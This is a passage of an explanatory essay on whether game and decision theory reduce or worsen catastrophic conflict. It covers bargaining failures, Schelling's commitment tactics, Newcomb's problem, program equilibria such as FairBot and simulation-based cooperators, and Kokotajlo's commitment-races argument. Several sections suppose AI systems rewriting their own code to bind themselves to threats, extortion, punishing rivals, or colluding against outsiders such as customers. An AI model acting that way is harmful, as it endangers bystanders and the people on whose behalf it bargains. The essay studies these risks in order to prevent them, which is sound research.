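# Whether a better understanding of game theory and decision theory prevents catastrophic conflict or makes it worse

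## Conflict, commitment and the two sides of the question

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. Decision theory is about how a single agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Economists and strategists have long applied both to war, wage disputes and blackmail. More recently, a small group of researchers has used them to try to prevent the worst things that powerful agents, including future AI systems, could do to one another and to bystanders. Conflict here means an outcome that leaves every party worse off than some agreement they could have reached. These researchers worry most about catastrophic wars and threats that someone carries out, which at worst could cause suffering on a very large scale (an "s-risk").

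Tobias Baumann, who writes on s-risks, argues in *Research priorities for preventing threats* that reducing the risk of threats takes "a good understanding of game theory and decision theory". His open questions include whether advanced AI systems could commit in advance to carrying out a threat, how anyone could stop them, and when a commitment never to give in defeats extortion. Extortion here means threatening a harm that would leave the threatener worse off too, in order to obtain a concession.

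The opposing worry is that the answers would be just as useful to the extortionist. In a footnote on his own page, Baumann gives a reason to hope that agents able to predict each other perfectly would never carry out threats, because a threatener who foresees surrender doesn't need to act on the threat, and one who foresees refusal has no reason to make it. A reader replied there that the threatener could choose not to predict the target's response. It could commit to threatening regardless of what kind of agent the target is, and the commitment would be credible because the threatener never examined the target. The reader added that a target could use the same strategy to its own advantage by committing to refuse regardless of what kind of agent the threatener is. If two such agents meet, the threat is carried out.

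### Three games

These arguments are easier to check in small games with fixed payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a typical prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

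The demand game is over 100 units. Each side either presses for 60 or yields.

| | Other yields | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Press** | 60, 40 | −100, −100 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each side does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, so there are two stable outcomes, and each side prefers the one in which it presses. If the other side presses with probability *q*, pressing is worth 60 − 160*q* on average and yielding is worth 50 − 10*q*. Pressing is therefore better only when *q* is below 1/15, or about 7%. In a third equilibrium, both sides randomise, each pressing one time in 15, and they crash in one meeting out of 225.

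In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a division of 10 dollars and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts a single dollar, so a proposer who knows this offers only one. But if the proposer can see that the responder has made a binding commitment to reject anything under 5 dollars, the proposer does best to offer 5.

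### Why costly conflict happens at all

It is hard to explain why two sensible players would end up in the −100 cell of the demand game, and war is hard to explain for the same reason. Fearon (1995) gave this puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division it ends in, and the puzzle is why they fight instead.

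His illustration has two states dividing 100 dollars. Either can start a war that costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30 dollars. More generally, if state A wins with probability *p*, the war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the stakes, and both states are indifferent to risk, then both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. That range is *a* + *b* wide, so costlier wars leave more room for agreement. An explanation of a war therefore has to identify what kept the two sides from settling within that range, and showing that both expected to gain from fighting is not enough.

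One obstacle is private information. If each state in the example is certain of victory, each values war at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 gives both 80. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement must rest on things that only one side knows. Telling each other may not resolve it, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve, and the other knows it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such talk as the "blustering" to be expected from St Petersburg. A costly signal, such as mobilising troops, is more believable, but it may work precisely because it carries a real risk of war. Some information also loses its value once shared. Before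 the war of 1904 Russia's leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could hardly explain its plan of attack to correct the Russians without making the plan less effective.

The second obstacle is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war but one will have reason to break it later. Fearon derives preventive war from this problem in a model where the parties know everything about each other. Suppose the stakes are worth 1 a year and both states discount each following year by a tenth, so that the whole future is worth 10. State B would win a war now with probability 0.7, but from next year on with probability 0.2. Each side loses 1 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now gives B 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A can concede everything this year, which is worth 1 to B,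 but next year A will use its new advantage to demand terms that B barely prefers to war. Those terms leave B with 0.1 a year, worth 0.9 in present terms, for a total of 1.9. B therefore attacks, even though a permanent 70/30 split would have given B 7 and A 3, against the 6 and 2 they can expect from war. The split fails because A has no way to commit to honouring it once it is strong. B attacks out of fear of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack from A.

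Fearon's third explanation is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds it the weakest, since side payments or a lottery can usually make a compromise possible. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, adapts an example of such a lottery from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries that agree on each side's odds of winning a war could let a trusted simulation decide who gets the territory, and so avoid fighting. But the loser of the draw may attack anyway. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems, which reduces Fearon's three explanations to two.

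Both problems look fixable with better knowledge, which could provide ways to verify strength and to make promises binding. But the second remedy could also do harm. Clifton expects advanced AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, which are restrictions on their own later choices that others can see are binding. He says this credibility makes it possible to carry out threats as well as to honour settlements. A device that lets a state bind itself to moderation would presumably also let it bind itself to a demand.

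### Hindsight, foresight and two kinds of problem

Very capable agents may fail to reach an agreement within the range even though they can all see that conflict is wasteful. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an online essay about conflict between AI systems, is partly a reply to people who expect otherwise. Conflict is always wasteful in hindsight (*ex post*), but an agent has to choose before it knows the outcome (*ex ante*), while uncertain about the other side, and the best choice at that point can carry a known risk of disaster.

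In the demand game, a player who thinks the other side is 95% likely to yield expects 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52 from pressing and only 49.5 from yielding, so pressing is the better bet. If both players hold that belief, both press and each loses 100, though neither has miscalculated. Fearon would ask what private information led them to such opposite expectations. The essay argues that private information isn't required, because agents with different origins may simply start with different beliefs about what sort of opponent they are likely to meet. How much weight this deserves depends on how far highly capable agents would converge in their reasoning, which nobody has shown either way. The essay still predicts that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to treating that as guaranteed.

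The essay also distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a collective action problem, both players want to move from 1 each to 3 each and need only a way to do it together. Agents that can make their cooperation depend on the other's have a way. In bargaining problems such as the demand game and the Ultimatum Game, all parties prefer agreement to conflict but disagree about which agreement. It is much less clear that greater ability helps here, because the obstacle is another agent whose ability may be growing too. Optimism about AI cooperation often rests on examples of collective action problems, but most of the danger from threats lies in bargaining problems.

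### The advantage of binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling drew nearly the same line in the 1950s. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) set aside the "efficiency" side of bargaining, the search for deals that benefit everyone, and took up the "distributional" side, where more for one party means less for the other. When both parties know the full range of deals they would each prefer to no deal, at least one of them would have been willing to retreat from any point in that range, so logic alone can't determine which deal they reach. A tactic can, and Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

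His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth 20,000 dollars and who would like to pay 16,000. Saying "16,000 is my limit" convinces nobody. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit 5,000 dollars on paying any more than that. At a price of 17,000 the purchase would now leave the buyer 2,000 worse off, and the seller can see this. The seller's best course is to take the 16,000. The buyer has won by giving up an option, and it helped to have fewer choices than before. (There is a catch, which Schelling also points out: the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.)

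In the demand game, the equivalent move is for one side to visibly commit to pressing. The other side must then choose between 40 and −100, so it yields. But both sides can use this tactic. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where a signed offer binds the signer at once but the other party learns of it only when the post arrives. Each may sign before hearing from the other, which leaves both bound to incompatible demands and prevents a sale. Later writers used the term "commitment race" for situations in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

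Being bound can also protect people from threats. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), mentions that England once severely punished people for buying off the pirates who raided its coast. Although the law seems cruel to the victims, it could protect them, because pirates gain little by threatening people who cannot pay. He concludes that being rational, well informed or in full control of one's assets is not always an advantage when facing a threat, and he lists breaking one's cheque-signing hand among the ways to evade extortion.

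### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

So far the agents have bound themselves through bets and laws. Some researchers think that an agent that makes decisions in the right way could have much the same advantage without these devices. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent must decide whether to take only the opaque box or both. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

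Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor has already made its prediction, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes brings 1,000 dollars more than taking only the opaque one. So a CDT agent takes both, and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on one's choosing it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars, so an EDT agent takes one box. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

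Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out the best-known member. It compares the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore doesn't consider the possibility that it takes both boxes after an accurate predictor expected it to take one, so it takes one. Unlike EDT, functional decision theory ignores correlations that don't run through a copy or model of the agent's reasoning. If a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself did no harm, EDT in its usual form would advise against smoking, but functional decision theory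 would give no reason to abstain.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts the million dollars in the second box only for agents who would leave the 1,000 dollars behind even after seeing the million. An agent that reasons from what it sees has reason to take both boxes. The updateless agent takes only the second, because the predictor fills it only for agents with that policy. In bargaining, such an agent could keep to its policy even after learning what a rival demands.

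These theories remain in dispute. Critics of CDT object that its agents end up poorer, and its defenders reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have brought no consensus, and offers a new defence of CDT. A moderately accurate predictor could exist today, using ordinary statistical patterns, and Neal thinks it is clear that one should take both boxes in that case. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, so the person could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Because the simulation's choice causally determines whether the box is filled, CDT would then also recommend taking one box. This argument about near-perfect prediction depends on the view that an accurate simulation would be conscious.

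The dispute matters for threats because a threatener often acts on a prediction about whether the target will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory resists blackmail without any prior commitment. A CDT agent can get some of the same protection by binding itself beforehand, just as it would bind itself to one-boxing if it could do so before the prediction. The theories differ most when an agent faces a situation it did not prepare for.

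### Who learns what

Whether a strategic insight does good or harm depends on whether the possible victim, the possible aggressor or the designer of the agents has it. One example is Schelling's insight that a visible commitment wins the larger share, applied to the demand game. If neither player has thought of it and both play the randomising equilibrium, they crash once in 225 meetings. If one player learns of it and visibly commits to pressing, the other yields, and the result is 60/40 every time, which is unequal but free of crashes. If both learn of it and neither can see whether the other is already committed, there is a serious risk that both commit to pressing and lose 100 each. Someone who designed both agents could use the same insight to bind both to yielding, for 50 each. More understanding therefore doesn't steadily improve or worsen the outcome, and a second player who learns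 the insight can undo the safety that the first one brought about.

In extortion the roles are less symmetrical, and theory might mostly help victims if aggressors already know the tricks. Schelling gives some support for this. He passes on a report that patients in mental hospitals often cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, attitudes that make them hard to threaten and good at coercing others, and he suggests that sophisticated people may have lost intuitions that theory can restore. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations before writing his ideas up, and continually saw them in practice. But the hospital report is second-hand, and both observations concern simple tactics that people can find by trial. They are weak evidence about something like the blind commitment on Baumann's page, which would be of little use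 to an agent that couldn't prove to others what it had refused to look at.

Designers can sometimes protect people who know no theory. Schelling gives the example of the secret ballot, where voters cannot prove how they voted, so there is little point in threatening them. Baumann thinks the main thing preventing extortion today is plausibly that it is illegal. These protections come from legislators who have authority over both parties, but a company or government that builds an AI system to bargain on its own behalf designs only one of the players and may well want that player to bargain hard.

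## Conditional commitments between agents that can read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, designers who each care only about their own side still both prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. But if one player visibly binds itself to cooperate no matter what, the other can get 5 by defecting. The designers therefore need conditional commitments, in which each side's action depends on what the other has committed to.

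Conditional promises such as "I will cooperate if you will" may not determine what the players do. If both players promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. If one promises to match and the other to mismatch, no pair of moves fits. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The paper's remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action, so each advertisement has to set one price for every advertisement the rival could print. In another example, a couple with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs hire divorce lawyers. A "flexible" lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive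 towards any other kind. If one spouse has hired a flexible lawyer, the other can do no better than to hire one too.

Computer programs suit this purpose because a program is both a list of instructions and a text that other programs can read. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing an action. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a "program equilibrium", even if the players meet only once. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) built a general theory on this idea.

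The program is fragile because it compares texts and ignores behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code makes the other copy defect. Two groups of designers with the same peaceful intentions, working separately, would almost certainly write different programs, which would both defect and get 1 each. A program could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but that only helps with those its designer thought of in advance.

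### Cooperation by proof and by simulation

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in ordinary formal arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as that arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

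It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each one's action depends on a proof about the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, according to which a formal system of this kind can prove P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
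2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
3. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P. So "A and B" is provable, both programs find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument for agents whose policies take each other as input.

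Barasz and colleagues consider it a fault that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator, so PrudentBot's owner gets 5 instead of 3 and the naive player gets 0 instead of 3.

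Proofs may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network whose workings nobody can analyse. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent is also simulating it, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. If two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after nine on average. It always ends in cooperation, which every level above copies, so both players cooperate. A player who always defects against this program gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average. Defecting occasionally also leaves the player worse off. Each defection gains the player 2, but the program defects about 90% as often as the player does, and the player loses 3 each time.

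*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, examines whether the different designs cooperate with each other. FairBot and the simulating program do. If FairBot cooperates, every simulation of it shows cooperation, so the simulating program is certain to cooperate. FairBot can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the simulating program cooperates, and it therefore cooperates too.

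With three players, each simulation can start two more. If each program simulates both of the others 90% of the time, the process has only a one in nine chance of ever stopping. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary rounds have come before, and simulates the others only in those earlier rounds. It can then respond to what they did, much as players do in a repeated game.

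The shared randomness is essential. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 pieces of gold, who get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate can try to run off with 14. The others can stop this by hiring lawyers, but only if two pirates each hire one at the same time, and then everyone gets 9. When the programs share their randomness, they can keep all three pirates cooperating. When each randomises separately, a pirate who defects three times out of four can average more than 10.6, because the others notice the defection on different occasions and so don't always hire lawyers together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no program relying on simulation alone can make all three always cooperate.

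None of these designs requires an unusual decision theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues against the view that only agents who reject CDT can cooperate in this way. The other program reads the one a CDT agent submits, so the agent's choice of program causally affects the other's response. Without such a program, a CDT agent choosing between cooperating and defecting will still defect.

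### The outcomes that programs can support

Tennenholtz's method works in any game and for many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The designers pick an outcome and write each player's part into a common program. For each player, they also include a punishment that holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Each program plays its part if all the texts match, and otherwise it punishes the player whose text differs. Programs can support any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as it gives each player at least what it can secure alone. Economists call this kind of result a "folk theorem", after a similar one for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

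Kalai and colleagues prove a fuller version of this result for two players, who can also use joint lotteries and remain free to make no commitment. They show how two parties could decide who gets an indivisible item without a mediator. Each party seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and their contract gives the item to one party if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. A party that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting the item, whatever the other picks.

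In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure only 1 alone, so the theorem also covers very unequal outcomes. Suppose the programs require player A always to cooperate and player B to cooperate 40% of the time. The payoffs are then:

- A: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2

Each program defects unless the other side submits the agreed text. A would get at most 1 by submitting anything else, so A's best choice is to accept 1.2. B could even cut its cooperation to one time in three, which would leave A with exactly 1.

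B's program is in effect a demand with a threat behind it, and carrying out the threat would cost B 3.2. If A submits a program that offers 3 each, it gets 1. The ability to make conditional commitments has solved the collective action problem and put a bargaining problem in its place, because the players now have to settle which of many stable agreements to adopt. If each submits the program that favours itself, the texts don't match, and they are back at 1 each. (In the demand game, such a mismatch would cost them far more.)

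The folk theorem shows that once everybody expects a lopsided agreement, no agent can do better by deviating alone, but it doesn't predict that agents will choose such an agreement. A designer who submits FairBot or Oesterheld's basic program is asking only for equal cooperation. But researchers in this field count it as progress when a design supports more outcomes, and the extra outcomes include unequal ones. With shared randomness, the programs of Cooper and colleagues can enforce payoffs of 1.2 and 4.2 as well as 3 and 3.

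Kalai and colleagues compare the difficulty of choosing to that facing a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think talking beforehand would probably be enough to make the two sides do so. That seems right when the contracts differ little, but talking helps less when each side wants a different one. Kalai and colleagues also suggest offering only commitments that lead to efficient or fair outcomes. Like the secret ballot, this requires someone with authority over both players.

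### How reading the other side can do harm

Greater insight can also destroy existing cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) models software agents, and institutions that can read each other's rules, as programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. One program, a version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Another, called CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

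CUPOD, which defects only if it finds a proof that the other program defects, looks like the friendlier design. If its proof limit is ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of that defection is longer than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Two CUPODs with a limit of ten characters cooperate with each other, since neither can prove anything. But if the limit is high enough, the FairBot argument from Löb's theorem applies with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so both find the proof and defect. Neither program was designed to be hostile, but the greater reasoning power that protects CUPOD from real defectors lowers each one's payoff by 2 when two CUPODs meet.

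Critch and colleagues conclude that existing game theory is poorly suited to such agents. They argue that if designers can't foresee the result of even a single encounter, it makes little sense to assume that the designers are in equilibrium with one another. This weakens any prediction that rests on the folk theorem. It is less clear how far the surprises carry over to human institutions, since a company that reads a competitor's bylaws doesn't search through every possible proof and can ask questions or wait.

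Simulation also has mixed effects. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other before choosing. Simulation can help in a trust game that Cooper and colleagues use. An investor can keep 3 dollars or send them to a recipient. Money sent doubles to 6, and the recipient either keeps everything or returns 4. Without simulation, a selfish recipient would keep everything, so the investor sends nothing, and the two end up with 3 and 0. If the investor can simulate the recipient and sends the money only to one that returns 4, they can reach 4 and 2. With one simulation, though, a recipient that returns 4 only 75% of the time would pass the test 75% of the time and average 2.25, more than the 2 it would get by always returning 4. If the investor runs two independent simulations and sends the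 money only when the recipient returns 4 in both, the recipient does best by always doing so.

The same ability can also hurt both sides. Suppose a trader can take either of two roads to a town, or stay at home. The town's ruler can watch one road. If the trader takes the unwatched road, the trader gains 3 and the ruler gains 1 from the extra business. If the trader takes the watched road, the ruler collects a heavy toll and gains 3, while the trader loses 1. A trader who chooses a road at random expects to gain 1, and the ruler expects 2. If the ruler can simulate the trader for free and so always knows which road to watch, the trader stays at home and both get nothing. The ruler would be better off without the ability but can't credibly promise not to use it. There may be no quick general way to tell which games are like this. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation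 can make both players better off is at least as hard as another general problem about games.

Being able to read the other side can be a disadvantage in bargaining, because it makes the other side's commitments visible. A player in the demand game who is sure to read the other's program and yield to "press" gets 40, but could expect about 49.3 if both randomised. Clifton therefore leaves the overall effect of transparency open. A country that watches another closely can detect a doomsday device before it is finished, but a driver in a game of Chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

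### Disclosing private information on conditions

Commitments alone do not remove the conflicts that come from private information. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that when players have private information, conditional commitments let them reach only outcomes in which nobody would gain by misrepresenting what they know. In some settings no such outcome is efficient. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, add programs that can reveal information conditionally, which lets players reach efficient outcomes that Forges's result excludes.

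The advantage is easiest to see in a case like Japan's in 1904, where revealing a strength would destroy it. Suppose two states are dividing 100 dollars, war costs each of them 20, and state B makes a single offer. State A has a one in four chance of having a secret plan of attack. With the plan, A would win 80% of the time and values war at 60. Without it, A would win 50% of the time and values war at 30. If B offers 60, A always accepts and B keeps 40. If B offers 30, A accepts only when it has no plan, and B averages 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 0 = 52.5. So B offers 30, which leads to war one time in four.

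If A revealed its plan unconditionally, B could prepare for the attack, making the odds even, and would still offer 30. So A keeps quiet and fights. With conditional disclosure, B submits a program that will give 65 to a state that proves it has such a plan, and 30 otherwise. A's program reveals the plan only to a program with that commitment. This avoids war. A gets 65 instead of 60 when it has the plan, and B's average rises to 61.25. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, also makes the point that being able to reveal information unconditionally is sometimes not enough for efficiency.

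For this to work, B must be able to check that the plan is real, since otherwise every state would claim to have one. A must know that B's program will determine what B does, and that B won't pass what it learns to its generals. Clifton describes the problem with two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but unless something shows that the code controls the robot's arm, a program that outputs "cooperate" is little evidence that the robot will cooperate. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, might help. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects more broadly that making agents reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

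Verifiable disclosure can also hurt those with no strength to disclose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A has the plan. Without disclosure, B now does best by offering 60, because offering 30 would get it only 35 on average. There is no war, and A gets 60 even if it has no plan. Once strong states can safely prove their strength, B can offer 30 to any state that doesn't. There is still no war, but an A without the plan gets 30 less. An extortionist could presumably use the same tools to prove that a threat is real, so some threats that sound like bluffs today might become effective.

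### Cooperation against outsiders

Folk theorems cover only the players' payoffs. In the story that gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two suspects "cooperate" by refusing to confess, which is good for them and bad for the prosecutor. Kalai and colleagues mention a much more common example from commerce. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price has made a conditional commitment. Although the promise sounds good for customers, when all sellers make it, each one's best policy is to charge the monopoly price.

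Suppose two shops have no costs and can sell 100 − *p* units between them at a price of *p* dollars. A monopolist would charge $50 and take in $2,500. If each shop charges $50, each takes in $1,250, but a shop that cut its price to $49 would win every customer and take in $2,499. Without price matching, the shops therefore undercut each other until the price is close to zero. If both advertise that they will match any lower price, a cut to $49 is matched at once and the shop that made it takes in only $1,249.50, so the price stays at $50. The shops don't need to meet secretly to keep it there, because each can read the other's advertisement. Compared with a price of zero, customers lose $3,750 in benefit, of which the shops gain $2,500 and nobody gets the rest. The example assumes identical goods and well-informed buyers, and it doesn't show how much real guarantees raise prices.

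A player can still lose out when other players defect together. In the pirate game, three pirates agree to take 10 pieces of gold each. If two of them defect together, they get 14 each, the third gets nothing, and two pieces fall into the sea. The third pirate can't punish them, because enforcing a fair split takes two pirates. The agreement therefore holds against any one pirate who leaves it, but the right two can gain 4 each by leaving together. An equilibrium in the usual sense rules out only gains from deviating alone. Barasz and colleagues mention work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on a stricter kind that also rules out gains from deviating as a coalition.

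Outsiders need somebody to limit which commitments the players can make or read. In the price-setting model of Kalai and colleagues, a newspaper or legal body already has to reject advertisements that don't lead to a definite price. The same body could also reject price-matching promises, if it wanted to protect customers and could recognise such promises. Recognising one would be fairly easy in a newspaper advertisement but much harder in a program that sets prices after reading its competitors' code.

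## Racing to commit first

Each designer in a program game has to choose a program without seeing the other's, and if the programs clash, neither can choose again. A designer therefore benefits from submitting early and making sure the other designer knows it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this incentive could draw very capable agents into disastrous conflicts.

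### Kokotajlo's argument

An agent that chooses only by the expected consequences of its actions ignores how its options came about, so it responds to bad options the same way whether someone arranged them to exploit it or they arose by bad luck. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one that committed first gets most of what it wants, because the other treats the commitment as a fact and adapts to it.

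An agent commits first if it binds itself before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. An agent that keeps studying its rivals may learn of their commitments, and it will then adapt to them. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little about its rivals, and perhaps little about game theory. Both would make better commitments if both studied for longer, but each gains by stopping a little before the other does.

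Agents that commit without knowing about each other can make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about the race for a while and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard economic definitions of a reasonable division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 fields, and A could farm all of them but B only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B uses the Nash solution, A claims 67 and B claims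 50. Each then regards the other's claim as bullying and is bound to punish it.

One objection is that agents this clever would foresee such an outcome. Kokotajlo replies that they would take it into account, but the pressure to be early would still make them commit sooner than is wise, when they may not yet be clever in all the relevant ways. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. He does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held". A year later, though, he thought the problem was one of the most important to work on.

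### How sure an agent has to be

The demand game shows how much confidence a blind commitment requires. Let each side lose *C*, instead of 100, if both press. With *q* again the chance that the other side presses, pressing is worth 60 − (60 + *C*)*q* and yielding is still worth 50 − 10*q*. Pressing is better when

*q* < 10 / (50 + *C*).

With *C* = 100 this gives the familiar threshold of 1/15, so two agents that each put the chance at 5% both press.

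A more destructive conflict makes pressing harder to justify. With *C* = 1,000, the threshold falls to 1/105, just under 1%. The same two agents now expect 7 from pressing and 49.5 from yielding, so both yield. But agents that put the chance of the other pressing at 0.5% still expect 54.7 from pressing. If both make that estimate, both press and each loses 1,000. They could plausibly make such a low estimate, since each may assume that the other is too frightened of losing 1,000 to press.

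If the players' beliefs are accurate, the higher stakes make the game safer. In the equilibrium where both randomise, raising *C* from 100 to 1,000 cuts the frequency of crashes from one meeting in 225 to one in 11,025. Each side's average loss from crashes falls from 0.44 to 0.09 per meeting. The danger arises when both players have wrong beliefs at the same time.

So far the agent has assumed that a rival who hasn't committed yet will settle for 50/50. In a race, it expects that if it hesitates, the rival will immediately commit. Waiting then yields 40, and committing now is better if the chance that the rival has *already* committed is below 20/(60 + *C*). For *C* = 100 that is 1/8. An agent that believes it is in a race will therefore accept nearly twice the risk of a crash, even though the payoffs haven't changed. This is one way Kokotajlo's argument could do harm simply because the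 agents it describes are familiar with it.

### Why neither side wants to look first

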